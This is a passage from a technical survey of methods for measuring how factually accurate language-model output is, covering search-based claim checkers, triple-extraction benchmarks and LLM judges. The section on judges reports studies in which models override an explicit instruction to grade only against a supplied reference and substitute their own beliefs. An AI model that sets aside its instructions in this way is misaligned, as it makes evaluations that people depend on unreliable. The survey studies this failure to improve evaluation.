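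For links between documents, enlarging the source would be better than relying on the judge's memory. GraphMERT's triples could be checked against the whole collection of abstracts, which would give credit for a connection made in another abstract and identify that abstract. This would take more work, and a search might miss the right abstract or find several that disagree.

The context-only standard is therefore the right one for a graph with citations, but a triple that fails it isn't necessarily false. The general-truth standard may be most useful for sorting these rejected triples into probably true and probably false, provided the judge model's training covered the subject and someone has checked its verdicts against human labels. In the cleaned baseline graph, about 36,000 triples would be listed as probably true but in need of a better source, and editors could look for one before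 deciding whether to delete them.

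## Checking claims against retrieved evidence

When a model answers from memory, there is no supplied text to check its claims against, so the evaluator usually searches for evidence. For each claim, it retrieves text from an encyclopedia or the web and accepts the claim only if that text supports it. This is still the context-only standard, but the larger source supports many true claims that a single document would not cover. Readers can also check a verdict by opening the retrieved page, which they could not do if the judge relied on its own background knowledge.

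FActScore checks claims against passages from Wikipedia, which suits biographies. Two systems from 2024, SAFE and VeriScore, use Google Search instead, so they can check answers on a wider range of subjects.

### SAFE

SAFE checks one claim at a time. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes how SAFE selects claims, and *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how SAFE searches.

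1. **Split.** A language model splits the response into claims, using a prompt adapted from FActScore.
2. **Rewrite.** The model replaces pronouns and other vague references.
3. **Filter.** The model decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check.
4. **Search.** The model writes a query and Google returns results, up to five times for each claim.
5. **Judge.** The model reads the results and decides whether they support the claim.

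A single claim can take 13 calls: two for rewriting and filtering, ten for five rounds of search, and one for the verdict. Song and colleagues found that rewriting and filtering 100 claims one after another with GPT-4 took 35 minutes, and that the filter removed some claims worth checking.

*FactAlign*, also from 2024, kept SAFE's procedure but searched Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. It reports that its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. Wikipedia was therefore a reasonable substitute for comparing responses, although the counts could correlate this well even if searching Wikipedia found support for fewer claims overall.

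### VeriScore

Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to need fewer steps. Its extractor processes the response one sentence at a time, with up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence as context, so it can put the right names into the claims from the start. It skips opinions, advice and fiction, and extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with details such as the time and place.

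VeriScore uses the claim as the Google query and collects the title, link and snippet (the short extract under each search result) of up to ten results. The judge accepts the claim only if the results support every part of it and contradict none. For example, the claim "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." fails if the results confirm the founding and the year but don't mention California.

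Three people labelled 320 claims using the same kind of search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and left 42% undecided. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the undecided claims into a single "unsupported" label. Search results conflicted with only 16 of the 144 unsupported claims, and for seven of those 16, other results supported the disputed part.

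In a separate comparison, human raters preferred VeriScore's list of claims to SAFE's in 93% of cases. The raters were asked to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which favoured VeriScore somewhat because its extraction prompt aims for this. Song and colleagues also scored 16 models, and GPT-4o had the highest average score, 66.5%. Newer models have replaced all 16, but the differences between tasks still matter. GPT-4o scored 86.7% on one set of factual questions and 51.5% on requests that ordinary users had sent to ChatGPT.

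### Precision with a target for length

Those percentages aren't factual precision. Because precision alone rewards short answers, SAFE and VeriScore combine it with a target number of supported claims, K. If C is the number of claims in a response and S is the number that the evidence supports, then:

precision P = S ÷ C

recall R = min(S ÷ K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

For each kind of task, VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims per response across all models. In 2024, K was 26 for biographies and 11 for the ChatGPT requests. The final score is the average F1@K over all responses.

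Suppose K is 20 and three models answer the same question. The last column instead uses the recall formula from VeriFastScore, a later system. This formula counts all claims towards the target, whether or not the evidence supports them.

| Response | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@K | F1@K, counting all claims in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and careful | 10 | 9 | 90% | 45% | **60%** | 64% |
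| Long | 40 | 28 | 70% | 100% | **82%** | 82% |
| Mostly unsupported | 20 | 5 | 25% | 25% | **25%** | 40% |

The long response scores much higher, although it contains 12 unsupported claims and the short one contains only one. Someone looking for ideas to follow up might prefer the long response for its 28 supported claims, while someone who will act on the answer without checking it might prefer the short one. The VeriFastScore formula is harder to defend, because it gives the third response full recall for 15 unsupported claims.

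This measure is also not strictly recall, because nobody has listed what the answer should contain. Any 20 supported claims get a full score, even trivial ones. K also depends on which models are compared. Adding a few models that make many claims raises the median and lowers the scores of models whose answers haven't changed.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that VeriScore favours long answers. Two versions of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0% and 43.5%, and they attribute the lower score to shorter responses, which averaged about nine sentences instead of 16. Refusals score 0. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used VeriScore to test methods for reducing errors. One method, which encourages a model to abstain if it is likely to be wrong, lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 65.6% to 30.2%. FActScore's formula leaves refusals out, so the same abstentions could have raised the model's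 score.

### Faster and cheaper checks

VeriScore needs fewer calls than SAFE, but it is still slow. For a typical response of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore requires 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verdicts, about 60 calls in all, and takes around 100 seconds (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025, *VeriFastScore*).

VeriFastScore retrieves evidence for each sentence instead of each claim. It combines the search snippets, and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, extracts and judges every claim in a single call. Rajendhran and colleagues trained this model on VeriScore's output. VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, and the two systems' scores for individual responses have a correlation of 0.80. It gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different verdict on 17.6%, and missed another 15%. These measures of agreement don't show whether either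 system is right when they disagree.

A snippet often leaves out the sentence that would settle a claim, so *FaStFact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence from whole web pages. To save time, it first looks for claims that need no search. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), FaStFact labels a claim immediately if the model's confidence is above 0.995. Those verdicts come from background knowledge, so a reader has no page to inspect.

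*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* also uses retrieval to check summaries, comparing each claim with both the original document and web pages. The judge therefore doesn't have to rely on memory to credit a true claim that the document doesn't contain.

EAVer, the newest of these systems, trains one model to manage the whole process. The model lists the claims, groups those about the same person or thing, and rates its confidence in each. If it has high confidence in a whole group, it gives verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches once for the group, writes a short note on what it found, and uses the note to check all the claims in the group.

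Zheng and colleagues compared EAVer with the older methods on two sets of labelled claims. The labels in the VeriFastScore data came from VeriScore, and people labelled the claims in FaStFact-Bench. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. "False support" is the share of unsupported claims that a method accepted, so lower is better.

| Method | Searches per response | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore data | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench | False support, FaStFact-Bench |
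|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 63.4% | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 63.4% | 60.9% | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6% | 65.0% | 36.3% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 73.4% | 74.1% | 35.9% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 61.3% | 70.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 65.1% | 72.2% | 42.1% |

EAVer uses about a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore and is more accurate on both sets. But it accepts more than a third of the claims that people identified as unsupported, which would noticeably raise a factual precision score. Its confidence ratings are only a rough guide to when a search is unnecessary. On the VeriFastScore data, it correctly judged 85% of the claims it had rated high confidence, 67% of those it had rated medium and 80% of those it had rated low.

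VeriScore scored only 63.4% on the VeriFastScore data, which is surprising because an earlier run of VeriScore supplied the labels. Zheng and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 and fresh searches, and those changes apparently altered many verdicts.

In this test, GPT-4.1 had a higher macro-F1 on the human-labelled claims from memory alone than SAFE and VeriScore had using the same model with search, which weakens the case for retrieval. Without search, GPT-4.1 also accepted more unsupported claims than VeriScore did (61.5% against 50.3%), so its higher score must have come largely from recognising supported claims that VeriScore rejected. A search that finds too little can make a judge reject claims it would have accepted correctly from memory. The comparison isn't exact, because each method extracted its own claims and Zheng and colleagues scored only those that matched a labelled one.

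### Knowledge bases without sources

Triples that a model generates from memory are harder to check when there are millions of them. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4o mini to list all the triples it could about the engineer Vannevar Bush. They then did the same for every named person, place or thing in the output, and repeated the process with the new names that appeared. The resulting knowledge base, GPTKB, contains 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities, and none of the triples has a source document.

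To estimate the accuracy of the triples, researchers drew a sample of 1,000 and searched the web for the head and tail of each one. Llama 3.1 70B then rated each triple against the top five snippets. It rated 31% of the triples as entailed by the snippets, 61% as plausible, 1% as implausible, and 7% as false. Factual precision is therefore 31% if only entailed triples count and 92% if plausible ones count too, so the accuracy of the triples remains very uncertain.

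A later version, *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), used GPT-4.1. A similar web check rated 75.5% of 1,000 triples true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false. People checked 100 triples by hand and found 75% correct and 14% incorrect. They couldn't decide about the rest, mostly because parts of the triples made no sense. The stronger model probably explains much of the rise in true triples, since GPT-4o scored far higher than GPT-4o mini in the first study. But the share of false triples also rose, from 7% to 19.5%. Either GPT-4.1 makes more specific claims, which are easier to refute, or the later check left fewer triples undecided.

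*GPTKB 2.0* (2026) is a smaller knowledge base, with 38.4 million triples, that distinguishes entities with similar names. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) lets anyone build such a knowledge base from any model. It deliberately includes a model's false beliefs along with its true ones, and refers users who want to tell them apart to outside evidence, such as that used in BeQu.

### BeQu

*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) introduces BeQu, a benchmark for triples that language models produce from memory. They object that the GPTKB checks covered only a few triples and relied on live search results, which change over time. Razniewski had also worked on GPTKB. For BeQu, they collected the evidence in advance and kept it fixed, so that every model is checked against it.

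The main set has 10,000 entities, drawn at random from Wikipedia article titles. Each article has at least 2,000 characters, and each entity has at least ten statements in Wikidata. A language model removed entities with ambiguous names or too little factual content. In March 2026, Giordano and Razniewski saved the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents for each entity. On average, each entity has about 15 documents and 19,000 words of web text.

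The subject model receives the GPTKB prompt, which instructs it to list all the facts it knows about an entity as triples. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 or more triples for very popular entities and five or ten for obscure ones, and instructs the model to return an empty list if it doesn't know the entity.

A search component cuts the saved texts into passages of up to 500 characters, about 464 per entity, and picks the ten that best match each triple. The judge, Gemma 4 26B, then decides whether those passages entail the triple, contradict it, or leave its truth undetermined. It must choose the third label, Neutral, if the passages conflict with each other. Precision is the share of triples that the judge labels as entailed.

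Unlike the K-based score, BeQu also measures recall against a real list of facts. Another model extracted about 110 reference triples per entity from the Wikipedia article and web snippets, and the judge decides which of them follow from the subject model's list. Perfect recall is neither likely nor desirable, because some of the web triples are noisy or off topic.

### Testing the judge with known answers

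Giordano and Razniewski ran two controls on the precision judge. They first gave it 7,479 triples extracted from the Wikipedia articles in its own evidence source, and it accepted 91.5%. They then replaced the tail of each of 3,065 Wikipedia triples with one from another entity's triple with the same relation, for instance giving one person another person's birthplace. The judge accepted only 2.2% of these.

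The second result suggests that the judge rejects obvious errors, but the altered triples were probably easier to reject than the mistakes models make. A birth year that is off by one or two is harder to spot than someone else's birthplace. In the first control, some of the rejected triples may have been wrong because the extractor misread the article, so the judge's true acceptance rate for facts in Wikipedia could be slightly higher.

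The judge did much worse on triples extracted from web snippets, accepting 56.2%. Giordano and Razniewski blame both poor triples and searches that missed the right passage. They don't say how much each contributed, but a true fact from a web page is evidently less likely to be accepted than one from Wikipedia.

They also compared the judge with human labels on 200 decisions. Agreement was 80% overall, 84% on the 100 precision decisions and 75% on the 100 recall decisions. With so few cases, the true figure for precision could plausibly be from about 76% to 90%. The judge is accurate enough to detect large differences between models, but not enough to trust each verdict.

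### The 2026 results

Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models in September and October 2026. Each model answered questions about the same 500 entities five times, and the judge checked 1,000 triples per run for precision and 1,000 for recall. To sample each triple, the researchers drew an entity first and then one of its triples, so an entity with 100 triples counted the same as one with ten. The table shows eight models, including the best and the worst by F1, which here combines BeQu's precision and recall.

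| Model | Triples per entity | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 64.0% | 34.9% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 84.4% | 26.4% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 88.7% | 25.0% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 55.1% | 24.6% | 34% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 88.7% | 14.0% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 77.4% | 12.4% | 21% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 4 | 92.8% | 8.9% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 27.6% | 5.6% | 9% |

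Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 came just behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, with F1 scores between 37% and 39%. The other ten models ranged from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 35% down to Llama 4 Scout at 12%. Precision was above roughly 73% for every closed model except Gemini 3 Flash, and below that for every model with downloadable weights.

GPT-5 Nano ranks first on precision but third from last on F1. It is a small model that gives only about four triples per entity, presumably those in which it has the most confidence. Ranking models by precision alone would make it look like the most knowledgeable of the 20. Gemini 3 Flash, which has the highest F1, gives more than ten times as many triples, and the judge found no support for over a third of them.

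Returning an empty list for an entity doesn't lower a model's precision either. In a separate test of ten subject areas, GPT-5.4 declined to answer about 32 of 100 people. Its precision on people was still 81.6%, but its recall was only 13.5%.

### The same model with different instructions

Precision also depends on how the evaluator asks for the triples. Giordano and Razniewski tried six prompts on GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout. One prompt restricted the models to a fixed list of relations from Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to label their content. GPT-5.4's precision with the ordinary prompt was 70.9% in these runs instead of 84.4%, because they used no extended reasoning.

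| Model | Free choice of relations: precision | Fixed Schema.org list: precision | Fixed Schema.org list: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 83.9% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.7% | 75.0% | 12.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 63.5% | 6.9% |

The fixed list raised precision by 12 to 18 points. It also cut the number of triples from GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek by more than half and produced some of the lowest recall in the test. The relations on the list are basic properties, which are probably easier to remember and to find on a web page. When the prompt named the Schema.org vocabulary without including the list, DeepSeek's precision was only 57.8%, barely better than with no vocabulary. The gain therefore came from the list itself, even though DeepSeek took only 59% of its relations from it.

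Another prompt first asked for a list of relevant relations and then for the tails of each one. With this prompt, DeepSeek's precision was 39.2%, 36 points below its best result. Asking about each relation separately may lead a model to give answers it would otherwise have left out, even though this prompt allowed it to say that it didn't know.

The requested number of triples had a similar effect. When the prompt's suggested number was five to ten for popular subjects and one for obscure subjects, DeepSeek's precision was 68.6%. When it was 100 to 200 for popular subjects and 10 to 20 for obscure ones, the average number of triples per entity rose from 11 to 56 and precision fell to 49.4%. GPT-5.4's precision fell less, from 77.7% to 71.5%, but its lists also grew to only 26 triples per entity. Recall improved for both models at first and then levelled off, so the longest lists added errors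 without covering more of the reference facts.

Raising the reasoning effort made little difference to the results for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.6, going from low to high effort raised recall from 17.2% to 30.6% and lowered precision from 85.3% to 76.9%. It returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities at low effort and for 15 at high effort. Published precision figures should therefore include the prompt, the reasoning setting and the number of triples.

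### What a missing match means

A claim without a match gets the same label whether it is false, the source is too small to contain the fact, or the search missed the right passage.

In BeQu, 11.5% of all precision verdicts were contradictions and 24.2% were Neutral, so about two thirds of the failures were Neutral. The contradictions are usually clear. For example, one model gave 1977 as the birth year of the cinematographer Robbie Ryan, while Wikipedia gives 1970. The Neutral cases are less clear. A model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, a part of Kolkata, but the retrieved passages gave its location only as Kolkata, so the triple was compatible with the evidence but more specific.

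The ranges below show how much the score depends on the treatment of Neutral triples. The lower figure counts them all as false, as BeQu does, and the upper figure counts them all as true.

| Model | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted | Possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 84.4–93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 27.2% | 8.8% | 64.0–91.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.1% | 30.5% | 14.4% | 55.1–85.6% |
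| Gemma 3 4B | 27.6% | 54.3% | 18.1% | 27.6–81.9% |

Neither extreme is realistic, but the true gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could be much smaller than 20 points, because Gemini 3 Flash gives more than twice as many triples and the less common facts among them are harder to confirm. GPT-5.4's lead over DeepSeek is more certain, since their ranges hardly overlap.

BeQu's source is incomplete. For 100 entities, Giordano and Razniewski increased the number of web documents from 20 to as many as 200 and had a model look for new information. The first 20 documents contained 55% of what they found in 50 and 41% of what they found in 200. Some of the additional material may be trivial or wrong, but a true triple can easily be missing from the saved texts. The GPTKB checks searched for each triple's head and tail together, which gave them a better chance of finding an obscure fact but might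 also return pages where the two terms appear together for some other reason.

Gaps in the source affect some subjects more than others. DeepSeek's precision was 63.0% on the most popular entities and about 51% on the rest. The model may be less accurate about obscure entities, or the web may contain less evidence to confirm its correct claims. Checking a sample of the Neutral triples against the wider web, as Min and colleagues did with ChatGPT's unsupported claims, would help distinguish these explanations.

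Some claims remain undecided however many snippets a search returns. One example from Song and colleagues is the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. None of the results connected the tigers with the period, and settling the claim would take a historian or a much more careful search. Other claims are too vague to check, such as one about an unidentified "systematic review" of nicotine research.

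Newer systems try to leave fewer claims undecided by searching again. *SAGE* (2026) describes an evaluator that summarises what it has found and uses the summary to write better queries, much as ElementCheck searches again for the unclear parts of a sentence. When sources disagree, *FactReasoner* (2025) estimates how likely each claim is to be true from the logical relations among all the claims and retrieved texts. BeQu's judge would label a claim Neutral if its sources disagreed, so a single mistaken web page can make a correct triple fail.

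An evaluator needs no evidence to check triples about invented subjects, because the right response is an empty list. Giordano and Razniewski asked three models about 100 things that don't exist, including the Dresden underground and the Gulf of Varennes. GPT-5.4 produced 213 triples about 22 of them, DeepSeek 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout 617 about 91. None of these triples count towards the models' precision scores, which cover only real entities.

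## When the judge uses its own knowledge against instructions

A judge doesn't always keep to the context-only standard. In the Samuel Oboh case, a judge accepted a claim that its passages didn't support, but this was only one claim, judged by a small model from 2023. To measure how often this happens, researchers need sources that contradict the judge's background knowledge, because when the two agree, the verdict is the same whether or not the judge uses the source.

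### Swapping the reference answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created this disagreement on purpose in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took questions with a short reference answer, replaced the answer with a different one, and had thirteen judges grade responses against it. For the question of who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, the original reference is Shere Khan and the swapped one is Bing Russell, an American actor. Each question has two responses, one matching each reference, which gives four pairings of response and reference.

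| Reference given to the judge | Response names Shere Khan | Response names Bing Russell |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan (original) | correct | incorrect |
| Bing Russell (swapped) | incorrect | correct |

A judge that follows the reference gets all four right. One that relies on memory gets the first row right and the second row wrong. The accuracy gap compares the rows:

accuracy gap = accuracy with the original reference − accuracy with the swapped reference

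A gap of zero means the swap made no difference. A judge that knew every answer and ignored the reference would have a gap of 100 points.

The questions came from four collections: NQ-Open (general knowledge), SciQ (science), PopQA (mostly about people) and FreshQA (including facts that change over time). For a random swap, Lee and colleagues replaced the reference answer with another of the same type from the same collection, such as one person with another. The table shows the results on NQ-Open in percent. The last two columns give the judges' errors with the swapped reference.

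| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference | Gap | Rejected the matching response | Accepted the original response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5 | 59.3 | 37.3 | 73.2 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6 | 64.2 | 33.4 | 45.7 | 25.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.5 | 69.7 | 28.9 | 49.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.3 | 71.1 | 27.2 | 49.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.9 | 69.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 98.7 | 91.5 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 16.4 |
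| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 7.4 |

GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. This is close to chance because GPT-4o rejected 86% of the responses that matched the swapped reference and also about 86% of the original ones. It apparently accepted a response only if the response agreed with both the reference and GPT-4o's own background knowledge, which no response could do here. On the same collection, Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 77% of the original responses although the reference contradicted them. A judge like GPT-4o would make a factual precision score too low when the source conflicts with the judge's background knowledge, while one like Qwen-2.5-72B could make it too high.

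### Larger judges and newer judges

Lee and colleagues conclude that the fault persists as models become more capable, and their results support this for model size. On NQ-Open, the gaps were 23.7, 30.4 and 24.2 points for Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1, the gap fell only from 30.8 points with 8 billion parameters to 27.6 with 70 billion.

But capability depends on more than size. OpenAI's successive models had gaps of 37.3, 27.2 and 2.8 points, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in each of its eight tests. Qwen-3-30B's gap was 28.9 points without thinking (extended reasoning before the answer) and 7.2 with it. The thinking version is a separately trained model, so the reasoning may not explain the whole improvement.

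Thinking also helped the small Qwen-3-4B only slightly. It lost 44.3 points on SciQ without thinking and 40.0 with it. With thinking, it accepted 93% of the responses that matched the swapped reference, but it also wrongly accepted 76% of the original responses. GPT-5 made few errors, but most of them were also wrongly accepting original responses, which raises a precision score.

### Evidence that memory is the cause

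A judge might fail this test because swapped references confuse it, regardless of its own knowledge. As a control, Lee and colleagues chose questions where a judge's answer differed from the original reference, and used that answer as the swapped reference. The gap nearly disappeared, so the judges could apply a swapped reference when it matched their background knowledge.

The control doesn't show that every disagreement causes errors. In these questions the original reference was the one that conflicted with the judge's answer, yet judges graded about equally well with either reference. Their background knowledge was probably weak, since they had got these questions wrong. Some of the disagreements were also slight. For example, GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the reference was "separationism".

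The strength of the conflict seems to matter. Lee and colleagues also tested plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what Iceland is made of. With these answers, Llama-3.3-70B lost 3.5 points on NQ-Open instead of 33.4, and GPT-4o lost 13.0 instead of 37.3. Errors in real sources are usually plausible, like "glaciers", rather than implausible, like "Bing Russell", so the smaller losses are a better guide to everyday use.

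Even when the SciQ reference answer was swapped for a plausible wrong one, Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 59% of the original responses, which it should have rejected. Some of this was general leniency, since it also accepted 31% of the plausible wrong responses when the reference was the original one. The remaining difference suggests that the judge can accept well-known science even when it contradicts the reference.

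Fame had a similar effect. When Lee and colleagues replaced people in the reference with either very popular or very obscure people, measured by Wikipedia page views, the gap was larger with the popular people for every judge. A judge may have enough information about Dwayne Johnson to reject him as the star of *The Elephant Man*, but none that rules out an unfamiliar name. On FreshQA, the gap was smaller for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change.

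### Telling the judge to ignore what it knows

The prompt behind these results instructs the judge to compare the response with a "gold target", but it doesn't explicitly forbid outside knowledge. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a stricter prompt, called Direct, which states that the target may differ from the judge's knowledge and that only the target counts. They also tried adding worked examples with swapped references, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and taking a majority vote over several rounds of reasoning. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy gap for random swaps, in points.

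| Prompt | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Direct | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Worked examples | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 35.0 |
| Reasoning with majority vote | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 | 39.6 |

The explicit instruction reduced the gap by 30% to 40%, so most of it remained. Reasoning increased the gap on three of the four collections, although it helped with plausible swaps. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one. In all 50, GPT-4o had overridden the reference with its background knowledge. For the Mowgli question, it wrote that the reference was wrong and that the answer should be Shere Khan.

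Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found the same conflict when models answer questions instead of grading. They established which answer a model consistently gave, then showed it a passage that agreed with or contradicted that answer. All six models did worse with contradictory passages, even though the prompt told them to ignore their own beliefs and rely only on the passage. The gap was largest for GPT-5.2, which scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. GPT-5's good results as a grader therefore don't guarantee that a newer model will follow the source in a different task.

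The passage sometimes influenced a model more than its background knowledge did. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to use only its own knowledge, a plausible contradictory passage cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. The conflict made little difference when a model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. This is a reason to have the judge copy the supporting sentence before it gives a verdict, so a program can confirm that the sentence is in the passage. The judge would still have to decide whether the sentence supports the claim.

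Sun and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's grades with those of human annotators on 50 answers. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the annotators and 0.90 between the annotators themselves. One question asked whether toothaches could be treated at home. The passage said that most were easy to treat at home and recommended sandpaper and motor oil, and the reference answer was "yes". The response repeated the passage, and GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. The concern was reasonable, but the grade was wrong because it was meant to measure agreement with the reference.

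### From answers to triples

A graded answer resembles a triple because the question supplies the head and relation, and the answer supplies the tail, as in (Mowgli, main enemy, Shere Khan). A judge that rejects an answer because of its own background knowledge could reject a triple for the same reason.

However, the reference answers in Lee and colleagues' test always settle the question, while a passage often doesn't mention the claim at all. The test therefore can't show how often a judge fills such a gap from memory. A passage also surrounds a surprising statement with details that may make it easier for a judge to accept. Some uses of background knowledge are legitimate. A judge needs it to recognise malformed triples, and GraphMERT's general-truth prompt explicitly allows it.

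An older experiment comes closer to testing sources that don't address the claim. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) used pairs of statements, each with one relation and two entities, much like a triple. They replaced the relation in the first statement with a random one, so that the first statement no longer supported the second. For instance, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't imply that he is a politician from Texas.

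The models still accepted some of these implications, and were about twice as likely to do so if they had separately labelled the second statement true (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the bias does no harm when the first statement is known to be true, because the expected verdict and the remembered fact then tend to agree. Instructions to ignore memory changed little. All three models are now obsolete. A manual check also found that about 10% of the random replacements happened to support the second statement.

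*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker effect. Nine models turned sets of triples into sentences, and judges rated from 1 to 5 how faithful the sentences were to the triples. Some triples contained true facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, while others had false or invented names and values in the same positions. Sentences based on false triples scored 0.05 points lower than those based on true ones when Kimi K3 was the judge, and 0.18 points lower when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview was the judge.

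This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, because the facts were obscure. Neither judge could reliably tell which sentences were false, so they had little background knowledge to conflict with the source. Kimi K3 still favoured true triples, scoring sentences based on them 0.35 points higher than human annotators did, but sentences based on false triples only 0.16 points higher. Telling DeepSeek which triples were false made it more lenient towards them but lowered its agreement with the annotators, so warning a judge about false sources can replace one bias with another.

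### Names and remembered outcomes

If a judge recalls facts through names, hiding the names should make recall harder. McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "location X" in one version and with random well-known names in another. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the valid implications with the original names, 75.7% with labels and 55.3% with random names, even though the correct answer depended only on the relation in every version.

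In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (October 2026) used masking to test whether models were remembering the outcomes of past fact-checks. They gave models 2,554 claims that fact-checkers had already settled, most of them false, and asked for verdicts without providing any evidence. They then masked names, dates and similar details and asked again.

| Model | Training data | True claims accepted | True claims accepted after masking |
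|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | includes 2020 | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| phi-4 | includes 2020 | 27.7% | 3.9% |
| GPT-2-XL | ends in 2017 | 39.4% | 68.6% |

Qwen3-14B's overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because it rejected more of the false claims as well as more of the true ones. For example, it gave the true claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 a 1.00 probability of being true when his name and the date were visible, and 0.00 when they were masked.

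Masking also makes a claim vaguer, which alone could lead a model to reject it, whether or not the model had memorized the claim. GPT-2-XL was the control, because its training data ended before 97.5% of the claims appeared. It accepted more true claims after masking, so vagueness doesn't make every model more likely to reject true claims. But GPT-2-XL is a much weaker model, and was less accurate than if it had always answered "false". A stronger model might reject vague claims for reasons that don't affect a weak one.

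Lu and Setiawan therefore also compared true and false claims. Masking lowered Qwen3-14B's probability of "true" by 0.28 on true claims and by 0.09 on false ones, whereas a general drift towards "false" should have lowered both by similar amounts. This is weaker support for their explanation than it seems, because Qwen3-14B already rejected 85% of the false claims before masking, so their probabilities had less room to fall. Lu and Setiawan also invited the models to use background knowledge, so the experiment shows that names help models retrieve that knowledge but doesn't show that a judge will retrieve it when told not to.

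Masking could help check triples if the passage and the triple use the same labels. It suits people and places better than medical concepts, because a judge that sees only (compound X, isa, compound class Y) can't easily tell whether the triple is well formed. Automatic masking also makes mistakes. In one of Lu and Setiawan's examples, the software labelled COVID-19 as a person.

### What the judge has to see

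Judges are less accurate when they rely on background knowledge instead of the source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges 1,100 claims with and without the source documents. Balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents, when guessing would give 50%, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents it was still less accurate than the cheapest judge with them.

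Kumar and colleagues also tried giving a judge the wrong document. In a question-answering test, the judge raised an average of 12.4 false complaints per correct answer when it had no source, 7.5 when it had the right source and 20.9 when it had a source from another question. The judge was therefore responding to the source and not relying on memory alone, and an unrelated passage can make it reject correct claims it would otherwise accept.

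Seeing the question may lead the judge to use its background knowledge. In another test without a source, the judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to produce its own answer and compare it with the one given, although the prompts also differed in wording. This is hard to avoid with triples, because the head and relation already amount to a question.

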